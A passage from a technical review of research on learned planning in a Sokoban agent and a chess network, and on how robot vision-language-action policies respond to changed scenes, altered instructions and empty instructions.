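Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for each square of the grid from one step to the next. Each update to a square's numbers depends mainly on the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. Five "thinking steps", in which the agent must stand still, therefore add 15 ticks.

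In a second set of levels, to solve at least half of those at each corridor length, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 and three when it was 14. Planning a route along the corridor would explain this, but so would almost any other way of taking the far box into account, because information in this network travels largely from neighbour to neighbour and so takes longer to cross a longer corridor.

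### Reading the planned moves

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from the network's memory. The first is whether the agent will later step onto the square, and from which direction. The second is whether it will later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers labelled the steps after each episode ended.

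A probe saw only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it had just 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could score well on plain accuracy by always giving that answer. They used the *F1 score* instead:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the answer "up", $P$ is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the true "up" squares that the probe labels "up". Averaging over the five answers gives each equal weight.

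The same kind of probe, trained on the raw board as a control, did far worse than the one trained on the network's memory. Adding the surrounding squares to a probe's input helped a lot with the raw board but hardly at all with the network's memory. The network apparently stores the plan for a square at that square.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and probed it on hard levels, where greedy play fails. The probe for the boxes' directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the probe for the agent's own directions had a score of 72.3. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

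### Watching the plan form

Reading the memory after every tick shows how the plan forms. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. In some handmade levels, the agent first planned a route through a corridor where it could not get behind the box to push it, then replaced that route with a longer, feasible one within a few ticks. In the levels with a box at the corridor's entrance, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the planned push changed from "onto the target" to "aside".

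These examples were selected, but averages over 1,000 episodes show the same improvement. During the 15 extra ticks, the plans became better predictions of what the agent would do. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately they could read a version's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time to think.

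Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent searches by evaluating possible plans and changing the bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues are more doubtful, because they found no stored values for competing plans, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. They suggest, with low confidence, that the network uses rules of thumb to improve a single plan without comparing it to others. Either process could take the blocked corridor into account.

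### Changing the plan to see whether behaviour follows

To test whether the plan influences the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solves by the short route. They then edited its memory to make it take the long one. If $g$ is the vector of 32 numbers at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for the answer $k$, the edit is

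$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

| Edited plan | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
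|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages five sets of probes over 200 levels. The results for untrained probes varied greatly between sets, so the evidence is much weaker for box routes in layer 1 than in layer 3. Edits worked less well without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own path, so part of the effect comes from closing off the short route.

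In the 200 corridor levels that the agent normally failed, adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, often led the agent to solve the level without the extra thinking steps. This is stronger evidence than a detour, since merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to make it solve levels it had been failing.

### Waiting until the plan is ready

The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it has learned to do this to gain time to think. At the start of such a circle, the plan in its memory had an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at matching moments in other episodes. Making the agent think for six steps before it moved removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When they retrained it with the option of standing still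 for a smaller penalty, it often stood still instead.

Ordinary reward training taught the agent to hold back in a way that suits a game with irreversible moves. But the agent doesn't wait often enough, since six forced thinking steps still raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the unaided agent had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

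### How the network rules out impossible pushes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without a probe. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers the network keeps for every square. Many channels each stand for one direction of movement, and a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction.

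To check this, the researchers erased what individual channels carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The weights that connect these channels show how a route grows:

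1. The network marks a first move next to each box and target.
2. Other weights copy a "right" mark to the next square on the right, or backward from a target to the square before it. They prefer straight lines to turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route from growing into them.
4. The negative values spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that an alternative can take over.
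5. Where two routes compete for a box's next move, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The second and third steps amount to part of a world model, since they encode where a move leads and which moves are impossible. The network learned from reward alone which moves are impossible. The same pattern appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

The agent usually chooses the shorter route because its network connects the box to the target along that route in fewer ticks. The route channels don't represent the cost of each step, so the order in which routes are completed serves as a proxy for their length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

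### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass through its 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether that single pass takes future moves into account or only recognises promising patterns on the current board.

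They used about 22,000 puzzles that Leela's network solves but weaker ones find difficult. Each has one clearly best sequence: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move, and so on. Their main test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Shift or remove a piece so that the first move is no longer best, and run the network again.
3. Copy the activations for one square in one layer from the second run into the first.
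4. Measure how far the log-odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall.

The network's choice of first move depended on information about the third move, which is the player's next. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land often mattered far more than other squares. Jenner and colleagues also found an *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, which carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Cutting that single link substantially reduced the odds of the correct move. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activations.

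Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed longer sequences and found effects for the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. How the network looks ahead varies a great deal with the position. When the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, disturbing the head that Jenner and colleagues found lowered the log-odds by 0.73, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to about 33. When all three moves went to different squares, disturbing any single head had little effect.

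Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it takes more than one continuation into account.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many positions in which Leela's network works out the right move but doesn't play it. They applied the network's final move-choosing stage to the activations after each layer, to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the readout from a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. These puzzles were chosen by the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues', except that the network failed to solve them.

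Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects, so look-ahead was working in them. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's late layers increasingly favour safety over attack. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had failed. The change favours attacking moves in general, so it might not improve play in ordinary positions.

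The last layer probably does more good than harm, since adding it raised playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 rating points in a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths. Playing safe is a good rule in most positions, but here the network follows it even where it has found a winning exception. In this *knowing-doing gap*, the network holds the right information but acts against it. So evidence that a network represents the applicability condition is not enough to predict that it will act on it.

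### What probes and edits can miss

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well a probe could read four facts about the Sokoban agent's future (middle column) and how often editing each fact changed the agent's action to match (last column).

| Fact read by the probe | F1 score | Average effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
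| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, yet editing the next-box information almost never works. Weak effects can also result from the choice of edit. When the researchers tried every alternative direction for a box and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for boxes rose from 49.3 to 82.5 per cent. In many of the earlier failures, the edit called for a push that would have trapped the box, and the agent did not make it.

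In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the route channels. Directly editing the route channels raised the best-case figure for the agent's direction from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent.

Bush and colleagues found that their edits worked less well when the vectors they added were too small or too large. They think overly large vectors work less well because they push the network into states unlike those it normally reaches. Changing the plan at one square also makes it conflict with the rest of the network's memory, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this conflict sometimes makes the network malfunction. Probes and edits of robot policies face the same difficulties.

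Richens and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a common argument for world models may assume its own conclusion. Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model because editing its internal record of the world changes its behaviour as if the world itself had changed. But if they assume that the agent responds suitably to such changes, they assume that it performs well under interventions, and Richens and Everitt's theorem already implies that an agent which does so widely enough has a causal model.

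The objection holds when consistency is assumed, but Bush and colleagues measured it. Their edits could have failed, and about a fifth of the box edits did, even in the best layer. They also edited the agent's planned moves, not its record of where the boxes and walls are. Their finding that the plan steers the agent therefore stands. The objection is stronger against their further suggestion that the agent has an implicit world model. The best support for that comes from the 2025 study of the weights, which encode where moves lead and where walls block them. This evidence doesn't depend on any assumption about how the agent responds to edits.

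Richens and colleagues also point out that with a trained probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or the probe. For Sokoban, the control on the raw board and the directly readable channels largely settle this. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probing may reveal knowledge in an agent that plans badly, which their own method could miss because it relies on the agent's choices.

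### Larger and altered levels

Bush and colleagues examined the agent's plans in several kinds of level not seen in training. The agent formed routes from boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and even when it was missing from the board, though it sometimes lost those plans later. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another in all five examples shown. When a wall was removed to open a shorter route, it switched in three of five. These examples are handmade and come without overall success rates, but they suggest that the agent may more readily detect when a planned push becomes impossible than when a better one becomes possible.

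Taufeeque and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent on boards that measured 10 by 10 including the outer walls, then tested it on a collection of other levels. The network's last stage accepts only the training size, so they replaced it with a simpler one and left the rest unchanged. The agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, 38 of 203 that were larger in one, and 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. The replacement chose the same action as the original only 77.9 per cent of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so it may account for some of the failures.

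The plans are also limited in length. On simple zigzag levels, the agent succeeded up to a size of 15 by 15 and failed at 16 by 16 and above, regardless of how much computing time it had. Taufeeque and colleagues later tried a 40-by-40 level, where the original network failed because its long routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 kept the routes stable, and the agent solved the level. The network's knowledge of where pushes lead was still usable on a board 16 times the area of those it had trained on, but the mechanism for applying that knowledge had been tuned to shorter routes.

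All these levels kept the rules of Sokoban, in which a push moves a box by one square and the goal is to cover the targets. The tests therefore show how well the plans work in new layouts, but not what would happen if boxes slid until they hit a wall or if the agent had to keep one target empty.

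## Robot policies given a changed scene or instruction

If a robot takes written instructions, an experimenter can change its goal and nothing else, for example by asking for the milk instead of the ketchup while leaving both where they are. Such a robot can run on a *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and an instruction to movements.

### How a VLA policy learns

Designers usually start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can, for example, locate a named object in a picture. They add a component that outputs movements and train the combined model to imitate demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an instruction and camera images with the movements that carried out the task.

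Many recent policies, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce a short sequence of movements at once by a method called *flow matching*. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, describe its training as follows:

1. Take a demonstrated sequence of movements $a$ and random noise $x_0$ of the same size.
2. Mix the two as $x_\tau=(1-\tau)x_0+\tau a$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1.
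3. Give the network the mixture and the robot's inputs, and let it predict the direction $v$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce $\lVert v-(a-x_0)\rVert^2$.

In use, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it has a movement to carry out.

This error depends only on the movements. If ketchup is the target every time a certain scene appears, a policy that uses the instruction has the same error as one that uses only the scene.

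### The four LIBERO suites

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm, with about 50 human demonstrations per task. Most tests use four suites of ten tasks each. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) analyzes the task files and shows how much the starting scene reveals about the task in each suite.

| Suite | Tasks | What the starting layout reveals |
|---|---|---|
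| Spatial | Put one of two identical black bowls on a plate | Probably the task, since the bowls start in different places |
| Object | Put a named object in a basket | The task, since each of the ten scenes has only one |
| Goal | Ten different goals in the same scene | Nothing about which goal to pursue |
| Long | Tasks with several stages | The task, except in one scene that has two |

Standard LIBERO scores provide little evidence of how policies behave when conditions change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts.

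### Changing what the robot sees

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of larger change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The table gives success rates for four of the policies, in per cent.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting position | Wording | Layout |
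|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

Modest changes to the camera or starting position could cut a policy's success rate from about 95 per cent to below 30. The drop varied a lot between policies, and six of the ten fell below 30 per cent when the camera moved.

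These failures are hard to interpret. If the camera moves, the ketchup appears in a different part of the image, and an arm that reaches for the right bottle may close its gripper beside it. The layout test is more informative because it adds irrelevant objects and moves the target separately. The added objects made little difference to five of the policies, but moving the target greatly reduced success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually is.

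Newer policies still succeed much less often under such changes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 trials. Success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent without disturbances and from 39.7 to 62.7 per cent with them. π0.5 did best in both conditions. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success rates to about a third of normal on average.

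One disturbance in LIBERO-MOR added competing content to the instruction. Even with the mildest version, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA almost never succeeded, while the other five policies kept 60 to 73 per cent of their normal success. OpenVLA-OFT must therefore be affected by the text, even though it coped fairly well with rewording in Fei and colleagues' test. But LIBERO-MOR always keeps the original goal, so a policy can still do well in it by recognising the scene.

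### An instruction that may never have reached the policy

Zhou and colleagues also changed the task, and reported that policies' success rates on LIBERO fell from more than 90 per cent to 0.0 per cent under some changes. On their public leaderboard, OpenVLA and π0 score zero in every suite when objects swap places and when the task changes.

Singh and Kanjilal found a software fault that affects LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside the task file, but the program that loads the task takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same, so the usual test programs pass the old instruction to the policy. A robot told to fetch ketchup could fetch it and still fail because the simulator was checking for milk. The fault also makes the rewording test meaningless, since the policy receives the original wording.

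Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard entries the fault affected. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.26 once it received the right instruction. The leaderboard lists 0.01. The re-evaluation results come from an online issue thread, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the test. But they had little to gain from reporting the correction, since it roughly halves the lead of their own system, RageVLA, over π0.5.

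The fault doesn't affect the tests with moved objects, where the instruction stays the same. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on these themselves. When the target swapped places with another object in LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 0.195 of trials. When the target moved along one axis of the table, success fell steadily with distance:

| Distance moved | 0 cm | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm | 35 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
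| Success of π0.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

At 35 cm, the object was out of the arm's reach in half the trials, but π0.5 also failed in every trial where the object was within reach. The task was feasible at 28 cm, since RageVLA, whose training data included many rearranged scenes, succeeded in 86.5% of trials there. The leaderboard's zeros for changed tasks are therefore unreliable, but the weakness with moved objects is real.

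### Asking for another object on the table

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction can redirect a policy within a familiar scene. They used the LIBERO-Object scenes and replaced the target's name in the instruction with the name of another object in the same scene. For example, "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and the policies had seen it in training, so fetching it was feasible. Only the instruction determined which object was the target.

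They tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They recorded which object the arm clearly moved toward and whether it completed the task. They then repeated the test with real robots in six scenes.

| Setting and policy | Went for new target | Delivered new target | Went for original target | Delivered original target |
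|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The arms usually picked up the wrong object and put it neatly in the basket. The CoinRun agents were similar in that they jumped and dodged competently but went past the coin. Learning to predict future images did not help the two world-action models choose the right object.

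When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success at the original task fell for all four policies in all four suites. This is good evidence that the altered text reached these policies, which LIBERO-PRO lacks. But naming a different object rarely made them fetch it.

### When the layout gives the task away

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also tested swapping instructions within a scene. The policy carried out the new instruction in 97 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Goal, which seems at first to contradict the preceding finding, but the same kind of policy did so in 0 per cent of trials on LIBERO-Object.

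The suites differ in what the policy needs the instruction for. Let $v$ be the image at the start of a task and $\ell$ the instruction. The conditional entropy $H(\ell\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains to someone who has seen the image. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. If they are equally common, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, and a policy that ignores the text can be right only one time in ten. In LIBERO-Object, each scene has one task, so the uncertainty is zero and

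$$p(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated movement. The layout is therefore a proxy cue for the request, as the green lamp was for the lock.

Xie and Alanwar also trained a single policy on both kinds of scene. It followed the new instruction in 98 per cent of trials where only the text identified the task and in 0 per cent where the layout identified it. The same policy can therefore follow instructions in one scene and disregard them in another, so saying that a policy "follows instructions" can be misleading unless the kind of scene is specified.

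If this explanation is right, damaging the instruction should do the most harm in LIBERO-Goal. Jiang and colleagues' random sentences provide one test. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports another, in which π0 received only a generic command such as "do something". The table shows how often each policy still completed the original task, in per cent.

| Policy and altered instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
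|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, random sentence | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| GR00T N1.7, random sentence | 53.2 | 52.8 | 4.0 | 59.6 |
| FastWAM, random sentence | 37.4 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 47.6 |
| LingBot-VA, random sentence | 75.2 | 49.2 | 12.0 | 79.8 |
| π0, generic command | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |

Success is lowest on Goal in every row, where it is about equal to or below the one-in-ten rate expected from guessing. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also attributes poor instruction following to LIBERO's training data, in which the image nearly determines the instruction.

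The ordering is the same but less clear when the instruction is altered less. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the object names with random nouns, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6 per cent of LIBERO-Object trials and 81.5 per cent of LIBERO-Goal trials. The second figure is surprisingly high, but their list of words to replace omits some object names, such as "stove", so the remaining words may have been enough to identify the task.

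### What the layout does not explain

Random sentences lowered success considerably in every suite, even though the layout is enough to identify the task in every suite except LIBERO-Goal. This suggests that the policies didn't use only the layout where it was sufficient. Strange text may disturb a policy even when it doesn't need the text to identify the task.

Fei and colleagues' results fit less well. When they removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell significantly only on LIBERO-Long. Without an instruction, a policy should not be able to tell the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks apart, so something else in those trials may have identified the task. The re-evaluation that Singh and Kanjilal cite also fits poorly. With the right instruction, π0.5 completed 53% of the changed tasks in Spatial but only 22% in Goal, the reverse of what we would expect from the layout, although some of the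 changed Goal tasks may have been harder to carry out.

*LangForce* (2026) reports that even on LIBERO-Goal, ordinary training produced a model that was overconfident in guessing the instruction's key nouns from images alone. This may be partly because some images come from partway through a demonstration. If the arm already holds a bowl, most of the other tasks are ruled out, although the starting scene rules out none.

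The layout also doesn't explain why a policy relies on one sufficient cue rather than another. In LIBERO-Object, the layout and the instruction each identify the task, so a policy could fit the training data by following the instruction. In another of Xie and Alanwar's experiments, a visual tag identified the task in every training image, but the policy never learned to use it. They argue that the policy could already fit the data by using the instruction. Which cue a policy learns may therefore depend on which cues it could use before that stage of training. π0.5 also behaved differently from their other policy. It followed the swapped instruction in 28 per cent of trials and completed neither the old task nor the new one in 42 per cent.

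Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that an instruction can affect where the arm goes without directing it to the right object. They recorded where the gripper first closed in LIBERO-Object scenes after the instruction named a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly named object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

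This result for π0.5 seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the policy usually went for the original object. The two studies used different pairs of objects and may have used differently trained versions of the policy. The original object may also have sometimes stood where the new one had been in training, in which case both descriptions would fit the same movement.

### Reading the requested object from the network

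Jiang and colleagues tested whether π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 represented the new target internally by training linear probes on their activations. These policies process text as *tokens*, roughly words or parts of words, each with its own vector of activations at every layer. The researchers averaged the vectors of the instruction's tokens and trained a probe to identify from that average which object the instruction named. Accuracy on new examples was essentially perfect, both before and after the policies were trained on the robot tasks.

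The probe result shows that training had not erased the new name. But the probe uses activations at the instruction's own words, which include the name. It could therefore succeed even if the network carried the word "milk" through all its layers without connecting it to the carton on the table. The result shows that the network encodes the request, but not that it encodes where the requested object is.

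Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, found a similar gap in OpenVLA. They kept the image fixed, changed the target's name and compared the policy's next movements $a$ and $a'$:

$$D(a,a')=\left\lVert\frac{a-a'}{\sigma_a}\right\rVert$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is how much each component of the movement normally varies. The movement counted as changed if $D$ was larger than it was for 95 per cent of harmless rewordings. A separate vision-language model identified the new target in every case, but OpenVLA's movement changed in only 6.8 per cent of cases. About 5 per cent of harmless rewordings would also count as changes under this threshold, so the new name had hardly any effect. When the instruction described the target by its position, the vision-language model identified it in 95.8 per cent of cases and OpenVLA's movement changed in 7.7 per cent. Another policy, Octo, changed its movement in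 42.7 per cent of the name swaps, so the gap differs between policies.

Probes can also detect facts about the scene, such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the gripper holds the bowl". Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained such probes on all 33 sets of activations in OpenVLA, and accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers. They expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern.

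A robot needs these facts to know when to close or open its gripper. But the data came only from successful trials in LIBERO-Spatial, where the bowl's position, the gripper's state and the stage of the task always change together. A probe could therefore score well by detecting how far the trial had progressed. As in Sokoban, plain accuracy can also be high because one answer is nearly always right. The researchers excluded only facts that were true in less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of recorded moments.

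### What attention leaves open

Jiang and colleagues next measured how much the instruction contributes to π0.5's and GR00T's movements. In these networks, *attention* controls how much information each token takes from every other token. For each movement token $i$ and input token $j$, they added up the vectors that $j$ passes to $i$ across all layers. They called the total $e_{ij}$ and computed the input's share as

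$$s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}$$

For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot, and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-arm tasks. Images or the robot's own position had larger shares.

An instruction with a small share can still have a large influence, because a few words can decide which object the arm goes to while the images supply all the details of the movement. Share and influence corresponded poorly in Jiang and colleagues' results. Random sentences reduced π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object (from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent) and RoboTwin's standard tasks (from 72.8 to 48.9 per cent), although the instruction's share was at least 15 times as large on LIBERO as on RoboTwin.

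Jiang and colleagues also examined which part of the image the target's name attends to. In the example they show, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up. After training on the robot tasks, the activations at the instruction's tokens depended more on the scene and less on the named object. They say these results don't establish what causes the failure. Attention might stay on the tomato sauce because the policy has already selected it in some other way.

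### Cutting the instruction's two routes

Zhang and colleagues tested the cause more directly in π0.5, where the instruction can influence movement by two routes. On the *grounding route*, image tokens get information from the instruction, and movement tokens then get it from the image tokens. On the *direct route*, movement tokens get information straight from the instruction. In 200 trials where the target had swapped places with another object, the researchers blocked one route at a time, leaving the image and text unchanged.

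| Condition | Trials in which the gripper reached the moved target |
|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding route blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

When the direct route was blocked, the gripper also closed at the target's old position about half as often. Information about the target's current position evidently influences the arm, but the direct route often overrides it and pulls the arm towards the remembered position.

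The increase to 64 is the stronger part of this evidence because, as with the Sokoban edits, simply damaging the network would be unlikely to improve its performance. Blocking the direct route also did no general harm, since the gripper still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict.

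The attention patterns fit this account. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not follow the bottle, and blocking either route in π0 never made the arm reach a moved target. All three policies started from the same vision-language model, in which attention did follow the bottle, and later trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this ability during earlier robot training, so a policy's failure on LIBERO may come partly from its training before LIBERO.

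Zhang and colleagues then used the two routes to steer π0.5 without further training. At each step of flow matching, they computed its prediction $v$ as usual and again with each route blocked. The difference that blocking makes gives a grounding effect $v_g$ and a direct effect $v_d$. They replaced the prediction with

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how strongly to amplify the first effect and suppress the second. (For $v_g$, they blocked only the main camera's image tokens from reading the object names.) On LIBERO-Object with moved targets, the arm reached the right object in 52.6 per cent of trials instead of 22.0, and success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. π0.5 had therefore contained usable information about where the object was in many of the trials it had been failing. The arm still missed the target in almost half of them, and the trials don't show whether the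 information was absent there or the correction too weak.

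## Whether robot policies know when not to start

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut four policies' success on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one simulated kitchen, to between 4 and 12 per cent. That score counts only the original task, so it does not show what the robots did in the other trials. Holding still would have been the right response to a meaningless sentence, and *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots do so.

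### Changing only the instruction

The researchers tested six policies trained on LIBERO tasks: π0.5, SmolVLA, Evo-1, the world-action model FastWAM, and two versions of GR00T N1.7, one released by NVIDIA and one they trained further. Every policy started from the same 200 states, 20 for each of the ten tasks. For each state, the researchers kept the objects and the random noise the same and varied only the instruction, so they could compare behaviour state by state. After every step, a program checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks, not just the one the state came from.

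Each episode of up to 300 steps fell into one of four categories:

- *completion*, if the robot finished any task
- *attempt*, if it finished nothing but its gripper touched an object or fixture
- *non-contact motion*, if it touched nothing but its hand moved 5 cm or more
- *non-start*, if it finished nothing, touched nothing and its hand stayed within 5 cm of where it began.

Only a non-start counts as holding still, and none of the six policies produced one in 200 episodes with an empty instruction. The table shows how often each policy completed the right task with a proper instruction, and how often it completed any task without one.

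| Policy | Right task, proper instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Any task, "do something" | Any task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, further trained | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

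Jang and colleagues count every completion in the last three columns as unintended. That is debatable for "do something", which asks for action, but the policies behaved much the same when given no text.

Without an instruction, each policy did some tasks more often than others. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 episodes, while NVIDIA's GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. Both policies began from the same starting states, so the difference must come from the policies and their training. These were only tendencies, however. When the researchers reran the two GR00T policies with different random noise, a given starting state led to the same outcome only 47 to 65 per cent of the time.

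The usual success score would not have shown most of this. Under an empty instruction, π0.5 completed the task that the starting state came from in only 9 per cent of episodes, and from that figure alone, a reader could easily conclude that the robot mostly did nothing.

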